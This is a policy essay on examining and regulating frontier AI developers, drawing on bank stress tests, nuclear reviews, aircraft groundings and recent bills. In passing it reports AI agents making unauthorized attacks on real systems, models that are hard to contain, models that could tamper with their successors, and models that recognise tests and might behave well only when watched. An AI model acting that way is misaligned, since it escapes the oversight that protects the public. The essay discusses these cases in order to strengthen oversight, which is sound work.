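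OpenAI came closest to calling a model dangerous in August, when it expressed doubts about Astra's cyber capabilities. Under its framework, "Critical" describes what a model can do before OpenAI adds safeguards. The company had not concluded that the risk remaining after safeguards was high.

### Doubts among the staff

Some employees are more worried than their companies' ratings suggest. Axios reported on November 24 that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their strongest internal models could be released safely. It also reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

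OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. The latter is true because an internal model can still speed up research or tamper with its successors. This counts against one idea staff were debating, which was to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

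This report is hard to weigh. "Many" could mean a few dozen people or most of the research staff, and employees who talk to journalists may be more worried than their colleagues. But they have seen the models, which almost nobody else has. Their doubts may be consistent with Anthropic's August ratings, because those ratings stop at July 15 and the employees may have been describing newer systems. If so, the published ratings were out of date within months. Anthropic's decision to pause general releases of new advanced models, reported six days later, suggests its executives shared at least some of the concern.

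### Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers

The best outside assessment of several developers is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. Except where METR noted otherwise, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions from publication. Google and Meta accepted scrutiny that many people associate only with Anthropic.

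The study is a limited guide to current danger. It was not designed to cover weapons or the other dangers on the developers' lists, and the companies took part voluntarily. Its assessment window also closed on March 16, three weeks before Anthropic published its update on Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz considers the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview equal to several ordinary releases.

Beyond that study, most of what is known about the risk comes from what the companies have written about themselves. Google DeepMind's safety framework covers most of the main dangers. Meta's framework left out loss of control, so a reassuring result under it would have been little evidence about that danger.

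SpaceXAI did not take part in METR's pilot, and METR does not name it among its past partners. Musk said some months before August that the company had no safety department because everyone there was responsible for safety. Mowshowitz called this "rather bonkers crazy, especially if true". A company needs someone whose job is to check its engineers, even if they all care about safety. Musk's remark is a reason to examine SpaceXAI closely, though it does not show how dangerous the company's models are.

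The mainland Chinese companies were missing from the counts of published safety frameworks, and METR lists no Chinese partner for its risk assessments. But outsiders can test the companies' open models, which they can't do with unreleased American ones. They can learn whether a model will help with a weapon, but not how its developer uses AI internally or whether the developer has more capable models it hasn't released. The Chinese models may be less dangerous for now because they are less capable than the American ones. But a developer that has released a model's weights can't recall them or add a filter later.

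### What scores for safety policies can show

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

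Almost all the companies had the same gaps. They generally did not state in numbers how much risk they would accept, specify the capability level at which they would pause development, or search systematically for dangers nobody had thought of. Collman and colleagues had made similar criticisms of five of these companies. A low score on these points is good evidence that a company has not made a particular commitment, and an outsider can check this by reading the document.

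A framework's score is much weaker evidence about danger. A company with a poor framework might have weak models and cautious staff, and one with an excellent framework might not follow it. For example, a reader scoring Anthropic's policy in 2025 would have given it credit for classifiers that were not running on the contractors' conversations. A company could also raise its score by rewriting the document, without making any model safer. The scores also go out of date quickly, and these predate Anthropic's rewritten policy.

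Policy scores are most useful for deciding what to ask developers. If none of the twelve companies has a good method for finding unforeseen dangers, an examiner should ask all of them how they look for such dangers and should not expect to find the answer in their documents.

### Shared dangers and separate ones

The best evidence that developers share a danger is finding it independently at more than one company. Weak monitoring of AI agents meets that test, since outside testers found new vulnerabilities at both Anthropic and OpenAI in about three weeks. Agents' unauthorized attacks on real systems also meet it, since they happened at both companies. In each case, Anthropic's problem was discovered only because someone looked for it.

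The leading developers are probably all automating AI research, although the evidence varies between them. METR has made a separate estimate of the effect only for Anthropic, and OpenAI has reported its own progress on a different measure. Google DeepMind has strong commercial reasons to automate the same work, but these are only indirect evidence that it has. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers is consistent with Anthropic having accelerated more than its rivals. A regulator would need internal data from each developer to find out whether it has.

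Other problems are, as far as anyone knows, specific to one developer. Anthropic's missing filters and training errors were its own mistakes, and fixing them would not reduce the risk at a competitor. OpenAI's training process was damaged in a way not known to have happened elsewhere. Meta's narrow list of dangers and Musk's account of safety at xAI also reflect choices that other companies did not have to make.

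Anthropic went eleven months without noticing that its filters were off, and it overlooked its models' access to the internet until another company's troubles prompted a search. Companies that have searched less, or published less, could have similar gaps. METR's list of its 2026 work up to November 5 has six entries about Anthropic alone, three about OpenAI and none about Google, Meta or SpaceXAI individually. Because the companies have received such uneven attention, the number of known faults at each is a poor guide to which is the most dangerous.

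## Examining every developer by the same test

Outsiders have examined Anthropic repeatedly, OpenAI a few times and most other developers hardly at all. Giving every developer the same examination would end this unevenness, but no government has done so for AI. METR's pilot at four companies in early 2026 came closest, but METR could examine only companies that volunteered and could not order them to change anything.

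A compulsory version would have six steps:

1. The regulator decides which companies to cover and publishes the list.
2. It sends them all the same demand for documents and sets a single date on which to judge them. Examiners get access to every model that exists on that date, including unreleased ones and versions without safeguards. They can also read the models' written reasoning and the logs of what the company's own AI agents have done.
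3. The examiners run one set of tests and put the same effort into each company, because a model that fails a task after two days of prompting may manage it after two weeks.
4. They compare the results. If every company has the same flaw, the industry probably needs a new rule. If only one has it, an order to that company may be enough.
5. They publish the findings company by company, and the examiner decides what to withhold.
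6. The regulator orders repairs by a deadline, and the examiners test again.

### Deciding which companies to cover

Most laws on frontier AI start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This number is easy to write into a statute, but it doesn't measure what the model can do. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason at length before answering. It outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

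A compute limit could also miss a whole company, such as one that has found a way to train models with a fifth of the usual computing power. Its best model might have taken 5 × 10^25 operations to train but be able to do what would normally require 2.5 × 10^26. The company might sell nothing, spend $3 billion a year on research, and run thousands of copies of the model to automate that research, so it may be close to recursive self-improvement.

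Whether this company would be covered depends on the rule. The table compares California's existing law, SB 53, with four proposals. One is Ball and Ramakrishnan's, and another is the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). The third is a federal draft linked to Anthropic, and its limits come from Rijo (2026), *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*. The last is AB 1, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in California on December 7, 2026. Its spending limit comes from her office's summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), and its compute limit comes from Mowshowitz (2026), *RTFB*.

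| Rule | Training compute | Money | Would it cover the imagined company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | More than 10^26 | Heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | No |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 | Audits for companies with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years | No |
| Draft linked to Anthropic | 10^25 | $500 million in revenue | It passes the compute limit but fails the revenue test |
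| AB 1 | 10^25 | Strongest duties above $100 million a year in frontier AI research | Yes, with the strongest duties |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | None | More than $1 billion a year in AI research | Yes |

Revenue is the worst of these measures. It shows roughly what a company can afford to spend on compliance, but a laboratory that keeps its best model for internal use may be dangerous and earn nothing. The FRONTIER Act requires an auditor only if a company meets both the spending test and the revenue test, so such a laboratory would escape audits even if it used more compute.

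The FRONTIER Act also lets officials raise its limits but not lower them. Raising them would spare small companies as computing gets cheaper. But if better methods made dangerous models possible with less compute, only Congress could extend the law to cover them. California's Department of Technology may advise the legislature on redefining which companies SB 53 covers, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill.

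Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model, partly because they think training compute will become harder to define. Reasonable definitions could include or exclude the computing power used to generate artificial training data, restart a failed run, or update a model that keeps learning after its release. Companies would favour the definitions that kept them below the limit.

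Ball and Ramakrishnan's better argument is that some dangers do not come from any single model. A company might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign state steals it, or hire a saboteur. It might own a capable agent that has no knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has a great deal, and the two could be dangerous together. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time.

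They also warn against a rule that applies only once a model shows a dangerous ability, because developers would then have a reason not to look for it.

A company could try to avoid a spending limit by splitting its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that the trick would be obvious. Smaller companies may one day be able to build models that help with biological weapons, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate those companies.

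Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach suits a common examination because examiners would need to look at security, staff and internal use anyway. But spending should not be the only criterion for covering a company. A start-up that spent $60 million a year and trained its model on the outputs of larger models would fall below both AB 1's limit for the strongest duties and Ball and Ramakrishnan's limit. A regulator could cover any company that exceeded either a compute limit or a spending limit. It could also test publicly available models from companies below both limits without needing the companies' cooperation.

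### The American bank test of 2009

In early 2009 investors did not know which large American banks would survive a deeper recession, so they distrusted all of them. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators examined all 19 bank holding companies with more than $100 billion in assets, which together held about two-thirds of the American banking system's assets.

The regulators gave all 19 banks the same two economic scenarios. In the worse one, unemployment averaged 8.9% in 2009 and 10.3% in 2010. Each bank estimated its own losses, and more than 150 examiners, analysts and economists checked the estimates against one another and adjusted them. The work took about ten weeks.

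The Federal Reserve published the results in May 2009 in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program: Overview of Results*. In the worse scenario, the banks would lose about $600 billion over two years. Ten of the 19 banks needed more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. The shortfall was $185 billion at the end of 2008, but asset sales and earnings since then had reduced it to about $75 billion, of which Bank of America needed $33.9 billion.

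The ten banks had 30 days to submit a plan and six months to carry it out. The Treasury had promised to supply capital to any bank that could not raise it privately, so the regulators could publish bad results without starting a panic. By November nine of the ten had raised enough. The tenth, the car lender GMAC, needed more government money.

Critics thought the test was too mild. In June 2009 the Congressional Oversight Panel, which monitored the bank rescue, warned that unemployment was on course to exceed the figure in the worse scenario. Unemployment averaged 9.3% that year. The panel also noted that the test stopped at the end of 2010, before many commercial property loans came due, and that outsiders did not have enough detail to repeat the calculations. The Wall Street Journal reported that several banks had persuaded the regulators to reduce their shortfalls before publication.

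An AI examination could copy the common scenarios, the comparison between companies and the deadline from bank stress tests, but the problems it found would be harder to fix. A bank that is short of capital can sell shares, and the regulator can tell from one figure when it has enough. A developer whose model deceives its testers may not know how to fix it, and there is no agreed measure of success. The regulator would often have to restrict the model instead, for example by keeping it away from certain work until the developer has solved the problem.

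### Europe's reactors after Fukushima

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, European leaders ordered a safety review of every nuclear plant in the EU, which had 132 reactors operating at 58 sites. National regulators and the European Commission agreed on a common set of questions about how each plant would cope with an earthquake or flood worse than it was designed for, or with a complete loss of power or cooling. Plant operators answered the questions, and their national regulators checked the answers. Teams from other countries then reviewed the regulators' reports and visited some of the plants.

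In its October 2012 report, the Commission found no technical reason to close any plant immediately, but nearly all needed improvements. Of 145 reactors examined, 54 did not meet current standards for calculating earthquake risk and 62 did not meet those for flooding. At four reactors, operators would have had less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power or cooling. The Commission estimated that the improvements would cost between €10 billion and €25 billion. It also found that some countries had still not carried out measures agreed decades earlier, after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

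The Commission had no power to order the repairs. National regulators drew up action plans, and regulators from other countries reviewed them. In 2014 the EU changed its nuclear safety law to require a joint review of a chosen safety topic at least every six years. This was slower than the bank test, but it made joint review a permanent requirement rather than a response to one accident.

Greenpeace and other critics complained that the review left out too much. A separate group of governments dealt with terrorism, largely in private, and the review did not cover evacuation plans beyond the plant's site. An AI examination could make the same mistake if it tested models for accidents but left model theft to a security agency that published nothing.

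Both reviews relied on the companies' own estimates, which officials then checked. This saved time and gave much of the work to the people who knew the plants and loan books best. The approach suits AI less well because examiners would have little past experience to help them catch a bad estimate, so they would need to run more of the tests themselves.

### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would require outside review, and it is the most detailed American proposal so far. Restrepo (2026) reports in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, and that its sponsors include three members of each party. The bill is before two House committees. If it has not passed when a new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

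Under the FRONTIER Act, a "large" developer would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to retain a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the framework was good enough and look at models used inside the company as well as released ones.

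At least every six months, the verifier would send its report to the company and the department at the same time, so the company could not ask for changes before officials saw it. The company would have 14 days to describe its planned repairs, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether they were adequate. If new evidence overturned an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have to report that within seven days. Officials could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to see whether another verifier reached the same result.

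These rules would have helped with some of the problems in Anthropic's voluntary reviews. The verifier could see unredacted material and would have to disclose any important limit on its access. The company could still redact the public version, but officials could read the original and decide whether a redaction was too broad.

Under the bill, two developers could still face quite different tests. Each verifier would propose its own tests and methods when it applied for a licence, and the department would set only minimum requirements. Nobody would have to compare the developers or estimate their combined risk. A model would be acceptable if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so every model could pass while the total risk kept rising.

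The bill is also vague about when developers must fix problems. A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to answer the verifier, but the bill does not specify a penalty for answering and then declining to make the recommended changes. It leaves the department to decide by regulation when corrective action is mandatory. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, the department would have stronger powers, including the power to suspend a model.

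The reviews could take a year or more to start, because the department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and very large developers would then have up to a year after the first suitable verifier received a licence. The bill would also bar states from imposing new transparency, outside audit or incident reporting obligations on developers, and it sets no later start date for that ban. States could therefore lose the power to require reviews before any federal verifier was carrying them out.

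### California's evaluators

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that prepare for outside review of AI developers without requiring it. SB 813 sets standards for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). According to a California Assembly committee, an earlier version of SB 813 distinguished between auditors checking whether a system met the state's legal requirements and a more demanding assessment of whether it substantially exceeded them. The committee noted that California had not yet required any developer to have an independent audit.

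OpenAI endorsed both bills before Newsom signed them. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote for the company that it would prefer assessments to be required at the federal level, where officials could set consistent standards for security and access. He added that the recent jump in AI capabilities had changed OpenAI's mind about some of the California bills it now supported.

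The strongest part of AB 1 would place embedded evaluators inside every developer that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research. The state would assign these outside assessors, who would have access like an employee's. Developers would also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, and report critical incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

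Bauer-Kahan's office argues that SB 53 gave companies too much discretion. It is unclear whether the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face met the law's definition of a reportable incident, so much of what the public knows about such incidents comes from voluntary disclosure. Mowshowitz strongly supports AB 1 but expects its drafters to fix some technical problems. He also notes that the state's Department of Justice is co-sponsoring it, which is rare.

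An evaluator inside a company can notice things that a visitor would miss. With access to Anthropic's deployment records, an evaluator might have found the eleven-month gap in its bioweapon filters within a week. But an evaluator who knows only one company cannot say whether its problems are unusual. California could compare the companies only if their evaluators ran the same tests and sent the results to one team.

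The two approaches may conflict. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in its present form, its ban on new state auditing rules would probably block AB 1's evaluators. A broader federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would for three years override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), but nobody has formally introduced it. California would then lose its state-chosen evaluators, and the largest developers would eventually get verifiers they had chosen themselves.

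Massachusetts could act before either. Its Senate passed an economic development bill that would require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. Mendelsohn (2026) notes in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the House version has no such requirement, and that the bill will lapse unless both chambers agree by January 5, 2027. Illinois already requires audits of developers, but the Massachusetts provision would require testing the models themselves.

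### Federal testing and the FTC's demands

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already tests some models before release, with the developers' consent. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint that would make these tests mandatory. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the proposal has two large limits. CAISI could not block a release, whatever it found, and the developer could release the model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline.

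A test without a veto could still be useful. A developer that released a model after an adverse government finding could not later claim it hadn't been warned, which might matter in court. Officials could also warn hospitals or power companies before attackers began using the model. But because of the deadline, the test's quality would depend on CAISI's staffing. If several developers released models in the same month, CAISI might finish none of the tests on time, without anyone breaking the law.

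Khan also warns that there are no agreed ways to measure loss of control or progress towards recursive self-improvement, two of the dangers OpenAI wants CAISI to test for. Under the blueprint, CAISI would develop these methods with the companies it tests. That may be the quickest approach, but it would give those companies influence over their own tests.

The FTC is already using compulsory powers to demand information from AI companies, which gives it access to evidence that a voluntary reviewer might never see. But its job is to police unfair and deceptive practices. A developer that openly described a high risk of catastrophe would not necessarily have deceived anyone, so an investigation could end without a finding on how dangerous the developer's models were.

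Another FTC power comes closer to a common examination. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency require many companies to answer the same questions, even if it suspects none of them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it used this power to ask seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, how they protected children who used their chatbots as companions. It could probably send every frontier developer similar questions about safety incidents, internal use and monitoring without waiting for Congress. It would still need technical help to check the answers, and such a study does not by itself allow the FTC to order companies to fix the problems it finds.

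### Finding examiners and keeping them independent

Examining every developer could require relatively few people. METR's study of automated research at Anthropic took roughly 28 weeks of one person's work. If examining each of four dangers at each of five developers took the same amount of work, one round would take 560 person-weeks, and two rounds a year would need about 24 people.

That estimate is probably low, because METR studied only one question and biological weapons tests need different specialists, some with security clearances. Even if the real figure were five times higher, a government could afford it. Recruiting the specialists would be harder, because the developers want to hire them too.

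The experts who design these reviews already move between the companies and the state. By the time Singer and colleagues published their study of SB 53 in November 2026, one of its writers had joined Anthropic and another had joined the California office that handles incident reports. Dean Ball, who advised on the study and co-wrote the proposal for regulating companies by their spending, had joined OpenAI. An examiner who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason not to offend it, though these moves don't show that the experts' advice was biased.

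The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every American nuclear plant but moves them after at most seven years to reduce the risk that they grow too close to the staff. AI evaluators might need to move much sooner because the technology changes so quickly. They could also agree not to take a job with a company for some years after examining it.

The more basic question is who chooses and pays the examiner. The best evidence on this is a large field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). When factories hired their own pollution auditors, the auditors reported that 7% of the factories exceeded a limit on particle emissions, but the true figure was 59%. For another group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and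 had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment achieved by itself. Still, its results support having the state assign evaluators, as in AB 1, rather than letting each developer hire its own verifier, as in the federal FRONTIER Act. The federal bill would require verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and they could lose their licence for approving inadequate protections. But it would also make them immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proved wilful misconduct, so a careless verifier would rarely owe damages.

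Khan suggests that government staff could do the assessments themselves, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. This might be faster than creating a market of private assessors, and it would prevent developers from choosing who assesses them. But the assessments would depend more on the government's independence, which a president or governor friendly to the industry could weaken.

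### Trade secrets

Developers have good reason to worry about giving outside examiners access. An examiner who visits every laboratory would learn secrets that the laboratories hide from one another, and would become an obvious target for spies. The same access could help a hostile state steal a model.

The FRONTIER Act would let developers restrict auditors' note-taking and copying, and require auditors to read sensitive material on the company's premises. These rules would protect documents better than ideas, because an auditor would still remember a useful training method. They could also make comparison harder if the team studying one company could not take its notes to the next. To make comparison easier, auditors could record results, such as the share of attacks that got past each company's monitoring, in a common format and leave the technical details behind.

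The need for secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold the results from the public. The Federal Reserve published each bank's expected losses without publishing its customers' accounts. An AI regulator could publish how long attackers took to defeat a company's safeguards without explaining how they did it. When a test measures whether a model can help someone build weapons, even a description of what the model can do might help someone choose which model to misuse, so the regulator might publish a rating and send the details only to officials.

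### Models that recognise a test

A model might behave well only because it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of test conversations and real ones. Given a random conversation of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Guessing would give 50%, and today's models are much more capable than those in the study. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily cheat on it, but it would have to recognise the test in order to cheat.

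Carmakers have exploited the same weakness on purpose. Volkswagen wrote software that detected when a diesel car was in a laboratory emissions test and turned up the pollution controls. On the road, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The deception was discovered after researchers measured the cars' emissions during ordinary driving.

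Examiners can read the logs of a model's ordinary work to see how it behaves outside of tests. Embedded evaluators would be well placed to do this because they could look at months of activity that nobody had staged for them. They could also disguise tests as real tasks, or plant a chance to misbehave in a model's normal work and see whether the model takes it. These methods would make it harder for a model to behave well only when it was being tested, though a sufficiently capable model might be cautious all the time.

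If developers learn what a shared test contains, they can train their models to pass it, deliberately or by accident, and every company's results will improve without any model becoming safer. An examiner could keep part of the test secret and replace that part each round. It could also give a second team a few weeks at each company to look for problems the shared test missed.

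## Licences, release approval and emergency orders

A common examination protects people only if someone has the power to act on the findings. Governments use three main powers over dangerous technologies. A development licence requirement means a company needs permission before it begins the work. Under release approval, a company may build a model but may not deploy it until an authority has cleared it or a waiting period has passed. A stop order suspends or ends an activity already under way.

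| | Licence to develop | Release approval | Stop order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prove the case | The developer | The developer | Usually the government |
| Usual standard | The company is fit to do the work | The model is safe enough to deploy | The danger is serious and present, or the company has broken a rule |
| Speed | Slow to set up, but applies before training starts | Delays each release by weeks or months | Days if officials can act alone, longer if a court must agree first |
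| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Not covered, unless the law treats internal use as deployment | Covered only if the law reaches use as well as release |

Evidence about AI is often ambiguous, so whether a model is allowed can depend on who has to prove their case and to what standard. Suppose experts put the chance that a new model is dangerous at 30%. A regulator that required developers to show a chance below 5% would refuse to approve it, while a court that required the government to show that the model was probably dangerous would let it run. The two would reach opposite results for any estimate between 5% and 50%. Karnofsky thinks developers may spend a long time unable to show that the risk is either low or high, so such cases would not be rare.

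In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) considered requiring licences to deploy frontier models, and possibly to develop them. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of widely used models, and that models can spread quickly. As an alternative to licensing, they proposed a supervisor that would identify and punish companies that broke safety standards. They worried about stifling innovation, but also about regulating too slowly.

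A 2023 framework from Senator Blumenthal's office would have made a licence depend on a company's risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. These conditions mostly concern how a company works, and a well-run company can still build a dangerous model. Licensing also favours companies that can afford to comply. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for a heavy certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers do not.

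Release approval assesses the model itself, but it can leave a large gap because a developer that failed to get approval could keep the model and use it to build the next one. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders asking that models be examined more before both internal and external deployment.

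A stop order does not delay safe models, but it may come too late. Nobody can recall a model whose weights are already public. Even a model that runs only on company computers may be hard to stop if it is running as thousands of agents. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would require the largest developers to preserve records for investigators and maintain the technical means to shut down their systems, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*. Without such a law, a government could order a shutdown that the company did not know how to carry out.

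### Orders against one company and rules for all

American law treats a decision about one company differently from a rule for an industry. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), Denver had charged individual landowners for paving a street, according to how much each had benefited, and the Supreme Court held that they were entitled to a hearing. In *Bi-Metallic v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), officials had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%. The Court held that the owners had no right to individual hearings, because the decision did not depend on facts about any one of them.

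To issue an order against one AI developer, the regulator has to make findings about that company's model, safeguards or conduct, and the company can dispute each of them. The order places no legal duty on the company's rivals, so the regulator would have to build a separate case against each developer it wanted to stop.

A rule for all frontier developers needs general findings. For example, a regulator might find that current methods of monitoring AI agents fail to catch deliberate concealment, and forbid developers from giving agents certain kinds of access until better methods exist. Tests at two or three companies could support that finding if the others used the same methods. A general rule suits a danger that comes from shared methods much better than a series of separate cases.

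There are only a handful of frontier developers, though, so a company could complain that a supposedly general rule was really aimed at it. The rule would be easier to defend if the regulator described the danger in terms of what developers do. Anthropic's missing weapons filters would justify ordering Anthropic to fix the problem. The regulator might also require every developer to check that its filters cover all its users, but it would need a reason to think that other companies could make the same mistake.

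Rules usually take longer than orders. A federal agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite and consider comments, and explain its final decision, which companies can then challenge in court. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, the House bill on outside verifiers, would give officials 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks through this process. An agency can skip the comment stage for "good cause", such as an emergency, but courts read this exception narrowly. An agency could use it to issue a temporary rule for every developer within days, then go through the full process for a permanent one.

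### The aircraft groundings

Aviation regulators can act on a shared danger before they have investigated every airline. On March 10, 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing all 157 people on board. Another had crashed in Indonesia less than five months earlier, killing 189. On March 13 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued an *Emergency Order of Prohibition* that barred US airlines from flying the MAX 8 and MAX 9 anywhere, and everyone else from flying them in US territory.

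The FAA's order cited wreckage and satellite data suggesting that the two crashes might have a shared cause. It made no finding that American, Southwest or United, the three US airlines that flew the aircraft, had done anything wrong. Federal aviation law lets the agency's administrator issue such an order, with or without notice, when they believe a safety emergency requires immediate action. The agency must then promptly begin a proceeding on the matter.

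The FAA had this power and was still slow to use it. China grounded the aircraft on March 11 and the EU on March 12, while the FAA was still saying it had no basis for doing so. A 2020 report by the House transportation committee revealed that, after the first crash, the FAA had estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a repair. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The FAA's eventual grounding order stayed in force for 20 months.

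The 1979 grounding of the DC-10 is a closer parallel to a sector in which some companies may be safer than others. In May of that year an American Airlines DC-10 lost an engine on take-off from Chicago and crashed, killing 273 people. On June 6 the FAA suspended the aircraft's type certificate, the approval of its design, which grounded the DC-10s of every US airline. The National Transportation Safety Board later blamed damage from American Airlines' maintenance procedure, in which mechanics removed the engine and its support as one unit. Continental used a similar procedure and had found similar damage.

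The suspension therefore also grounded airlines that had maintained their aircraft properly. They lost 37 days of flying, but the FAA could not have known at first which aircraft were safe. The FAA also barred foreign DC-10s from American airspace, and in 1981 a federal appeals court held that this broke a duty under international law to respect other countries' safety certificates.

These precedents apply only partly to AI, because an aircraft type is comparable to a single AI model rather than to the whole industry. Grounding the MAX stopped airlines from flying it but did not stop them from flying Airbus planes, so passengers could use other aircraft. An order against one AI model would similarly stop people from using it, but they could switch to a rival developer's model. An order addressing a sector-wide danger would have to cover something that the developers share, such as a training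 method or a way of running agents. There might then be no safe substitute, except perhaps older models.

### Emergency powers already in use

No American statute gives an agency general authority to stop a dangerous AI model. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department instead used export law, sending Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign person could use the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In response, Anthropic withdrew the models from all users, including Americans.

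The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). A senior official told Fox Business that the company had been reckless in responding to problems with its new release (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The head of the department's export bureau later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026). The department withdrew the order on June 30, after 18 days (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

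The order was fast, but it was a poor template for handling a sector-wide danger. It covered two models from one company, and the official's explanation concerned that company's conduct. It also left American employees free to use the models internally, so it could not have stopped automated research. Its legal basis is uncertain too, because export laws cover transfers of technology abroad and, according to the Harvard Law Review blog, nobody has settled whether a developer exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question.

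The department could have written a wider rule under the statute it relied on. *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, also from Cyber Security News, identifies the statute as a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies. That section allows the department either to tell a particular person that they need a licence or to publish regulations for everyone. General rules for models with similar cyber capabilities would have had the same gap for domestic use, but would have treated equally dangerous models alike.

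Soon afterwards, the government got a similar result by asking OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model. The company had planned to open the model to everyone, but began with a small group of trusted partners instead. The administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, regards this as a practice of government approval for frontier models. If so, the practice has no published test, deadline or right of appeal.

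Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, objects that officials had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes and that Anthropic had no due process. He accepts that the June decision may have been justified, but argues that officials will keep making such decisions case by case until Congress gives them a proper procedure. This argument is persuasive, though a statute would also need to preserve some of the speed that improvisation allowed.

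Article 93 of the EU's AI Act explicitly allows the European Commission to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission may also tell a developer to comply with its legal duties, or to reduce a systemic risk if an official evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can turn any promises the developer offers into binding commitments.

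The Commission can use this power without showing that a catastrophe is imminent, but the power is meant for action against particular companies. The Commission would have to justify a decision against each developer whose model had the fault. The power to restrict or recall also applies to models on the European market, and does not clearly cover a model that a developer keeps for its own research in California.

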